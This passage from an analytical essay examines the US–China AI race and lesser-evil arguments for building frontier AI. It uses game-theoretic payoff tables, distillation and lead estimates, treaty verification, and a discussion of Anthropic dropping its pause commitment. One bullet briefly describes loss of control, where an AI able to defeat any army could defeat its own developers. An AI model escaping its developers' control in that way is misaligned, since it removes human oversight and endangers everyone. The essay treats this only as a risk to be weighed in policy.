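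The third premise compares one side's victory with its rival's, but a decision to race also depends on how the rival's victory compares with a catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, on the possibility that a test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Someone who agrees with him can believe the third premise and still refuse to race.

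The fourth premise fails if the rival copies the leader, because the leader's progress then speeds up both of them.

AI companies use the same argument about each other, and often add that their competitors are less careful. Rodriguez says a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A government can stop a race between companies by imposing one rule on all of them, but no government can impose a rule on both the United States and China.

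### When racing pays

An example with invented numbers shows how the third premise affects the decision. Two countries each choose whether to race or to pace their AI development. Each country values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at b, and an accident at 0.

- If both pace, each wins half the time, and the risk of an accident is 5%.
- If only one races, it wins, and the risk is 30%.
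- If both race, each wins half the time, and the risk is 40%.

For example, when b is 0.2 and both countries pace, each country's average result without an accident is (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6. Multiplying this by the 95% chance of avoiding an accident gives 0.57. The table shows a country's expected result in each case.

| Value of a rival's safe win (b) | Both pace | Only we race | Only the rival races | Both race |
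| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

At b = 0.2, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.36, although each would get 0.57 if both paced.

At b = 0.6, each country should match the other's choice to pace or race. This is a trust dilemma, and with this value of b, a country should pace if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pace.

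At b = 0.9, pacing is a country's best choice whatever its rival does. A country that paces while its rival races will lose the race, but losing is less bad for it than the extra ten percentage points of accident risk.

The accident risks are the same in every row, so two people can agree completely about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about racing. With these risks, if b is above about 0.47, pacing is the better reply to a rival that paces. If b is above 0.75, pacing is also the better reply to a rival that races. But if racing added no risk, it would be the better choice at every b below 1. An official who thinks careful and hurried development are about equally safe therefore has a reason to race even against a fairly benign rival.

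The two countries may also see each other differently. If one puts b at 0.2 and the other at 0.9, the first races, the second lets it win, and both face a 30% risk of an accident.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach similar conclusions from a more detailed model. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses takes full precautions and loses speed, but might still win. According to their formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race should each pause if the other does, as long as losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If losing control would be about 8.9 times as bad, each should pause whatever the other does. These thresholds correspond to values of b of about 0.6 and 0.9. If the outcome of the race is twice as uncertain, the thresholds fall to about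 0.8 and 2.2 times, because taking fewer precautions is then less likely to decide who wins.

The model also covers the case where one state is ahead. The leader may decide to pause because it will probably win anyway and mainly fears an accident, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. In that case, the leader's pause does not lead both states to slow down.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a mutual pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is evidence about what experts and voters think, but the American government has since become more opposed to slowing down. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper also models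 the race as a single decision, whereas real governments can watch each other and change their minds.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

In these examples, states choose only between racing and holding back. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let several teams decide exactly how careful to be:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
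2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. Teams take more risks when there is more enmity between them, and usually also when there are more teams.

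Less obviously, information about capabilities can also raise the risk. The last three columns of the table give the chance of a disaster in four cases, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
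| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 35% |

When all teams know each other's capability, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team could profit by cutting corners to overtake it. A team that knows nothing about its own or anyone else's capability cannot tell whether the race is close, so it has less reason to take risks.

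The last row is an exception, because public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. A weak team that knows only its own capability tends to neglect safety because it cannot tell whether its rivals are just as weak. If it could see that they were, and did not much mind losing, it could be more careful.

Companies and governments today learn a lot about each other's progress from public tests of AI models. But the paper by Armstrong and colleagues is a weak argument for keeping that progress secret. They point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, an effect their model leaves out. The paper better supports the claim that close races are dangerous, since a developer with a large lead can take precautions without falling behind.

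### Three policies from one race

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, aimed to remove regulations that slow AI down, speed up the building of data centres and promote American AI abroad. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A month before the plan came out, he had put the lead at three to six months and warned that strict regulation could let China take the market, according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*.

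Amodei also believes that the United States is racing China, but he thinks democracies can use their lead to work on safety. He writes that they can slow down by as much as their lead before Chinese projects overtake them. He therefore wants to make the lead as long as possible by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic contrasts two scenarios for 2028, one in which such measures have given democracies a commanding lead and another in which China is close behind. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends the same measures, as well as stricter controls on chipmaking equipment.

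The plan to get ahead of China first and slow down later requires someone to decide when the lead is long enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China no longer depends on measurements of how good the models are. For example, people point to China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's, but China doesn't have enough advanced chips to turn that electricity into an AI lead. Others worry that Chinese researchers are going home, although of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If people keep finding new reasons to fear that China is catching up, they can always use "get ahead first" to argue against slowing down.

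*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the same race and recommends cooperation instead. Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then describe three dangers that follow from these assumptions:

- **War.** A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories first. If it can steal the technology instead, the leader loses much of its lead.
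- **Loss of control.** AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when its developers would find it hardest to control. If it could defeat any army, it could defeat theirs.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their own citizens as over foreign enemies. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

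*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) builds on this work and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

In the two-player example, these dangers lower the value of racing. At b = 0.2, if the risk of disaster when one country races alone were above 43% instead of 30%, each country would do better to pace whenever the other did, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma.

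Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is already a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. A larger benefit from cooperation would lower that threshold.

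Another of their examples shows why cooperation could still fail. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. So a government that fully understands the danger may still race if it does not trust its rival enough.

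The argument that racing could provoke an attack is most effective against people who expect AI to bring total victory, since they have the most reason to expect the losing side to attack. It is less effective against people who expect a more ordinary advantage in trade or weapons, because they have less reason to fear racing. However, they also have a weaker reason to race, since they would lose less by coming second.

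### How far behind China is

The length of America's lead matters to all three policies. Epoch AI measures it by comparing when American and Chinese models reach the same score on its index of capabilities. Since 2023, Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an estimate of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It puts China 6 to 7 months behind now, and 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work. The second figure relies mainly on a calculation by the Institute for Progress:

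1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
3. Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

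The calculation leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch measures. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, each worth a little over three months. This suggests that American companies would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their computing power.

The least certain number is the 6.5 months from distillation, which the Institute for Progress based on limited evidence, including experiments by DeepSeek. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the known cases as very mixed, and says it is hard to tell how much other use of American models went undetected. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is similar to ChinaTalk's estimate.

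According to ChinaTalk, following American work probably saves Chinese companies more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way to do it. They can also buy training data for much less a few months after American companies do, learn which research ideas worked, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk would also add about two months to the current gap, because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before that.

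Other estimates of the current gap vary. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two or three months and says the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its chip controls. Part of its evidence is how many people use Chinese models, which depends on price as well as capability. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American and British government experts found the Chinese model Kimi K3 about six months behind American models at cyberattack and defence. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months as the United States made it harder to rent chips abroad and American companies cracked down on distillation. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that others collect from its models by 90–99%, but it expects people to find ways round them.

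If Chinese companies depend on American progress, they will slow down somewhat when American companies do. Suppose American companies work at half speed for a year and so make six months' worth of ordinary progress. If Chinese companies start seven months behind and continue at their usual speed, they will end the year one month behind. If having less to copy slows them by a quarter, they will end it four months behind.

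Delaying only the public release of new models might shrink the United States' lead even less. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese companies would get models to learn from about six months later too, so the gap might hardly change.

Copying also makes it hard to take the lead. Epoch AI's analysis of how companies with little computing power keep up lists three methods: innovating faster, reproducing the leaders' innovations, and training on the output of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Only the first could take a company past the leaders, although the other two could bring it close enough to try. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. He banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation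 could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leaders.

These estimates make a short American slowdown look much less risky, but they do not show that the United States could stop for years by itself. Chinese companies that were 14 months behind could catch up during a two-year American stop, even with nothing new to copy. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban would therefore need China to take part, whereas Amodei's waiting period might not.

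### How China has reacted

The Chinese government responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing American companies of fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to a TechRadar article also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, went further and said that both sides of the American debate want to hold China back. In it, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American officials want to stay dominant and that American companies talk of slowing down to put pressure on competitors. He predicted that no company would actually slow down.

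These statements come from a state-controlled newspaper, so they may not reflect what Chinese leaders privately believe. But Amodei does pair pacing with a call for tighter controls on China, and a Chinese official could reasonably infer that he wants to preserve America's lead. An official who expects the United States to keep racing will want China to race too, even if b is 0.6 and both countries would prefer to pace. The measures that give the United States time to slow down can therefore make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

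Negotiations over distillation have had little success so far. In July, American officials complained to Chinese regulators about companies that collect the output of American models. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

Chinese researchers have their own arguments for caution. In a 2024 speech, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, said that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line". The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that few in China's AI industry dispute that the country's safety work has fallen behind capability. Taken literally, the principle implies that developers should wait for safety to catch up, which is close to Amodei's view.

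### Verifying an agreement

Even if both governments wanted to pace AI, each would need a way to check that the other was doing so. Katzke and Futerman say a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. A project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can detect. Governments could also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips.

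Sacks, who opposes strict regulation, has made a similar point about smuggling, saying it is easy to check that racks of AI chips are where they should be because they are eight feet tall and weigh two tons. But the White House says that the company behind Kimi K3 trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. Even if a rack is in the right place, inspectors would still need to know who is using it.

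Checking compliance with an AI treaty would require governments to know what the technology is being used for. Governments often avoid arms control because an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating can also reveal military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is most severe when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is found throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI in general, so Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty covering all of it to work. They think a treaty on superintelligence could work, because only a few very large projects would be able to build it and no economy depends on it yet.

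They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many small data centres, or if better methods greatly reduced the number of chips needed. Pacing is also harder to check than a ban on very large training runs. To enforce a ban, an inspector has to find out whether such a run is happening, but enforcing a rule like Amodei's waiting period would mean telling safety research from work on the next model.

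The payoffs determine how reliable the checks must be. In the two-player example at b = 0.6, each country must think the other is more likely than not to comply. At b = 0.7, a 16% chance of compliance would be enough. At b = 0.2, even perfect inspections would not help without penalties, because each country would gain by racing while the other paced.

Katzke and Futerman think penalties would hardly be needed, since a rational government would not want to restart a race that could destroy it. Yudkowsky disagrees, and wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an air strike.

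*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that inspections could also do harm by showing both sides how close the race is, which might tempt them to cut corners if the agreement broke down. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether a country had kept to the limit. The Institute for Progress wants the government to help build a data centre where outsiders can verify everything the chips are doing, and to fund research into checking compliance. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' computing power without their cooperation.

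## Arguments from the lesser evil

An official who wants the United States to race because a Chinese victory would be worse is making a lesser-evil argument. This kind of argument defends a harmful or risky act on the ground that the realistic alternative is worse. AI companies rely on one when they warn that AI could kill everyone and go on building it. It has three steps:

1. The act is risky or harmful.
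2. If we don't do it, something worse will happen.
3. We are therefore justified in doing it.

The second step supplies the baseline, which almost entirely determines the result. Suppose a new company's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Founding the company adds ten percentage points of risk if nobody else would build such a system, but removes ten if the company takes the place of a careless rival whose system would have had a 20% risk. The company is equally careful in both cases, so studying it alone can't show whether the argument succeeds.

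### "Someone else will do it"

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. The excuse seems to justify far too much, since a hired killer could also say that someone else would always be willing to do the job. Yet it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

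Glover argues that asking what would happen if everyone did the same is little help. An accurate description of the scientist's act is "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take". If everyone in his position did that, there would be as much weapons research as before.

Glover thinks the side effects provide a better answer. The scientist could do useful work elsewhere. If he refuses on principle, he may influence his colleagues, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

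Glover uses the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. For example, people who see others selling a currency lose confidence in it and sell too. The belief that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway could spread similarly, because each respected scientist who founds a company for this reason gives investors and other scientists more evidence of a race. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) makes the related point that if one company builds the most effective version of an ethically dubious model, others are at a disadvantage unless they pursue the same research.

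Glover also considers people who say that their contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go without lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, a company that brings dangerous AI forward by three days might say that nobody would notice, but 100 such companies would bring it forward by 300 days.

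These replies do not always defeat the excuse. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good than harm by taking the weapons job. He also doubts that people should refuse to take part in wrongdoing when others will suffer as a result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives more weight to integrity, and holds that it matters whether we ourselves build a bad model, even if someone else would build a worse one.

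### Replaceability

Philosophers call a worker replaceable if someone else would do the job in their absence. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) argues for judging a worker's impact by how it differs from what their replacement's would have been. A charity doctor who saves ten lives a week adds only one if her replacement would have saved nine. By the same reasoning, an engineer may do no harm by joining an oil company if she causes no more pollution than her replacement would have, and she may do a lot of good by giving away her salary.

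One of MacAskill's examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. A safety-minded AI company cannot easily do the same, because it needs models good enough to attract customers and influence its rivals. It therefore has to be better at the dangerous work than the company that would replace it, as well as more careful.

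Comparing a worker with only one replacement can also mislead. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the replacement leaves another job, which someone else fills, and so on. He later added, in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), that employers often leave a skilled job empty if the person they want turns it down. Top AI researchers are scarce, so one who refuses to build more capable models may slow the work down after all.

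An act may be unjustified even if it prevents more harm than it causes. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) discuss cases in which someone can prevent harm only by acting against another person's rights. The classic case is diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They argue that such an act is wrong if it saves too few people, permissible if it saves more, and required only if it saves a great many. In one illustration, diverting the trolley is permissible if it saves at least three people and required if it saves more than 15. So even if a company shows that it makes the world slightly safer, it has not shown that anyone has a duty to join it, and perhaps not even that its work is permissible.

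The company has a good reply about the risk of extinction. It endangers the same people its rivals would, so if it lowers the overall danger, it lowers it for all of them. MacAskill thinks such acts are much easier to justify than those that save some people by harming others. The reply does not apply to smaller accidents, such as a cyberattack by the company's own agents, whose victims might have been safe if the company did not exist.

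### The case for founding OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders made the replaceability argument before the company existed. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

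OpenAI also said it would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AI, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further and promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise fits the argument, since a company that competes only because its rivals are careless has no reason to compete with a careful one. But OpenAI itself would have to decide whether a competitor was careful enough.

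Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has described its strategy as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. A forum commenter, kouteiheika, quotes the passage and asks sarcastically what could be safer than helping the American military kill people. The objection is that a company can be more careful than its rivals about losing control of AI and still do other kinds of harm.

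In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says he once wondered whether to work on AI at all. He decided to because he thought the size of the risk depended on how people built AI. Anthropic's founders believed that their company's existence could lower the risk from the whole industry.

### Race to the top

Race to the top is Anthropic's name for a leading developer drawing rivals towards safer practice by example and competition. Amodei says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes three ways in which it works:

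- Anthropic publishes safety techniques, and other companies adopt them.
- Responsible practices attract the best researchers, so other companies copy the practices to compete for staff.
- Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public to oversee the industry.

Amodei says that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but worries that candidates might praise the practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its competitors a false idea of what recruits care about.

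Amodei says a company has more influence on its rivals if it is ahead of them, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

### Adding up the effects

Suppose, using invented numbers, that any existing developer would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built the first extremely powerful system, while a new company would have a 10% chance. The new company has a 25% chance of building the system first. If nothing else changes, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 10%, or 17.5%.

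| What happens | Overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| The company does not enter | 20% |
| It enters and nothing else changes | 17.5% |
| Its entry also speeds everyone up, adding 3 points | 20.5% |
| Its example also makes rivals safer, removing 1 point | 19.5% |
| As in the last case, but its own risk is really 15% | 20.75% |

The new company lowers the risk by 2.5 points by replacing more dangerous developers. If it also adds three points by speeding everyone up, it does net harm. If its example then removes one point, the net effect is to lower the risk by just half a point.

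In general, entry lowers the overall risk if

s(r − e) + x > a.

Here, s is the chance that the new company builds the system, r is its rivals' risk and e is its own. The company's example lowers the overall risk by x, and the speed-up raises it by a. With the numbers above, the company does net good only if its own risk is below 12%. If it estimates 10% and the true figure is more than two percentage points higher, it does net harm.

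The first benefit also depends on which rival the company displaces. If it mainly displaces one whose risk is 12%, the benefit shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 0.5. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which had also promised to be careful, and their departure may have made OpenAI less careful.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Analysts can count a company's customers, but that doesn't show how likely the company is to build the decisive system. The risk figures are personal estimates. Measuring the speed-up would require knowing how quickly OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

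There is some evidence about the effect of Anthropic's example. In September 2023 it published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, setting out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and that some companies now use similar filters to block help with biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that such policies also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This shows that companies and governments copied the practice, but not how much this lowered the risk or whether they would have adopted something similar anyway.

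### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a lesser-evil argument for the change. It argues that the risk that matters to society is the total from all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

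The announcement gives three further reasons. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so Anthropic could not make a strong public case for action. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Second, the federal government had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

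The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to follow some of the industry recommendations if it is confident that other developers are following them too. It also publishes safety goals for itself, which it says are not "hard commitments", and releases a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

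Some people had expected companies to weaken their promises. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports researchers' argument that companies had less than a 20% chance of being able to show with high confidence that their models were safe, and were unlikely to stop making them more powerful if they couldn't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he credits it for saying so openly before it had to break one.

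Anthropic is right that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. In the numerical example, if the new company withdrew and the faster pace continued, the other developers would be more likely to build the system and would have less time to make it safe. But an unconditional promise can influence rivals, who have less reason to match a promise that applies only if they act too. If every company will hold back only if the others do, they may all continue even though each says it would rather stop. OpenAI had already weakened its policy in 2025 by adding an exception in case a rival released a dangerous system, so companies may copy each other's exceptions as readily as their safeguards.

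MacAskill's advice to people who take morally doubtful jobs for good reasons is also relevant to the change. He worries that their colleagues might gradually corrupt them, and suggests that they announce their intentions publicly or even bind themselves legally. The pause promise could have protected Anthropic in a similar way. But such a promise protects a company much less if the company can drop it when competition gets harder, which is when it is most tempted to cut corners.

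However, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model in November 2026 did not depend on its rivals doing the same. The company is still willing to accept some disadvantages alone, although it chose how long the delay would last and has not promised another.

### Judging one's own company

The argument for entering the race requires a company to compare its own care with its rivals', which its founders are poorly placed to do fairly. If four companies each believe that they are half as dangerous as every competitor, at least three of them are wrong. They might all be sincere, because each knows its own precautions in detail and mostly sees its rivals' mistakes. Anthropic raises a related concern in *Core Views on AI Safety*, which says that the company's belief in AI's enormous impact might be biased by its work on AI.

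Outside scrutiny, such as Amodei's embedded evaluators and the external reviews in Anthropic's new policy, could catch some errors in a company's view of itself. But it would mainly examine how safe the company's models are, and the lesser-evil argument also depends on how the company's existence affects everyone else.

Lesser-evil arguments can also leave out better options. The founders of a new company might compare leading the frontier with staying out of AI, when they could also stay slightly behind the leaders, study existing models or campaign for regulation. Suppose that the company in the example settled for second place. Its chance of building the system is then 15%, its entry adds one percentage point of risk instead of three, and the example it sets removes 0.7 points instead of one. The overall risk is 18.8%, which is lower than if it tries to lead (19.5%) or stays out (20%).

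Some of Anthropic's supporters thought it had chosen this middle course. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, but that it later released models it described as advancing the frontier. A commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalls an employee saying that the company wanted to stay close enough to the front for its research to be relevant, but not at the very front. The commenter feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that seemed to care most about safety, were speeding AI up by racing each other. Both accounts of what people at Anthropic said are second-hand, but several of its later models have clearly led the field.

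Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and so encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even the "top", the best safety practice Anthropic offers, is far from adequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a rival that copied everything Anthropic does would still be too dangerous. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy works even if Anthropic is in second place.

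In the essay that Mowshowitz was criticising, Amodei had already written that the strategy is less powerful from second place. He also says that competition pushes companies towards worse practices whatever Anthropic does, so somebody has to push the other way. He does not expect good examples to be enough, and says that nobody should trust technology companies to regulate themselves completely, which is partly why he now proposes a law. If every frontier company had to meet the same standard, Anthropic could slow down without leaving its place to a less careful rival. It would then need another reason to keep building at full speed, such as the benefits of AI or the threat from China.

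### Surveillance as the greater evil

Opponents of slowing down use the same form of argument when they say that AI is dangerous but that the power needed to restrain it would be worse. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, argued this in four private lectures about the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. Newspapers reported on leaked recordings. Thiel takes dangers such as nuclear war and AI seriously, but he fears that people will be frightened enough to accept a world government that promises peace and safety, stops science and can never be removed. He said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

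Bostrom considered much the same choice with more sympathy for control in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have wanted to use one, so cities could have survived only if governments could stop almost everybody who tried. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing individuals and at cooperating with each other.

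To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and that AI scans the recordings for signs of a forbidden weapon. He doesn't recommend introducing this now, and he warns that a government could use it for oppression. But he thinks it might be the lesser evil if the alternative were the destruction of civilisation.

The surveillance a slowdown requires depends on how many people could break the rules. Only a few companies have the computing power to train frontier models, so a waiting period like Amodei's would need inspectors in those companies and their data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would go much further, since it would apply to anyone with more than about eight advanced chips. If a laptop were ever enough to build a dangerous system, governments would have to watch almost everyone. Thiel's objection is therefore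 strong against a permanent worldwide ban and much weaker against a rule that covers a handful of companies.

Fear of surveillance can even be a reason to slow AI down. Governments may demand far more intrusive powers if dangerous AI becomes cheap before anyone has a defence against it, and better AI would also make it cheaper to monitor whole populations. Someone who agrees with Thiel about tyranny might therefore prefer narrow limits now. Thiel could reply that governments rarely give up powers, and that an agency set up to inspect data centres might later inspect many other things.

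The disagreement also depends on how bad tyranny would be compared with extinction. Suppose a slowdown lowered the chance of extinction by five percentage points and raised the chance of a permanent world tyranny by two. Someone who opposed the slowdown for this reason would have to think the tyranny was more than two and a half times as bad as extinction. If the slowdown raised the chance of tyranny by ten points, they would only have to think tyranny was more than half as bad as extinction.

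### Delay as the lesser evil

People who want to slow AI down also make a lesser-evil argument. They accept that delay has victims, including people who will die of diseases that AI might have cured, but consider this a smaller evil than an irreversible disaster such as extinction. They reason that a government can lift a two-year limit and still get most of the benefits later.

This is true for humanity as a whole but not for people who die during the delay. Bostrom's point that everyone now alive will die even without AI makes their loss harder to dismiss. The argument also assumes that the delay would end, that people would use the time well, and that no careless rival would overtake everyone else in the meantime.

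Many philosophers think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. MacAskill notes, for example, that it does not seem right to kill 100 civilians by bombing a target in order to save 101 others. On this view, a company whose AI kills people has done something worse than a regulator who holds back a cure. In the earlier calculation of lives saved, a year's delay had to cut extinction risk by 0.8 points to be worthwhile. If causing a death counts three times as much as failing to prevent one, a cut of about a quarter of a point is enough.

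Glover is sceptical of the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. A patient could also object that a regulator who forbids a company to develop a cure is doing more than failing to help. If the regulator is as responsible for the patient's death as the company is for an accident, the deaths count equally and the required reduction goes back up to 0.8 points.

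## Who uses which argument, and what studies of the debate found

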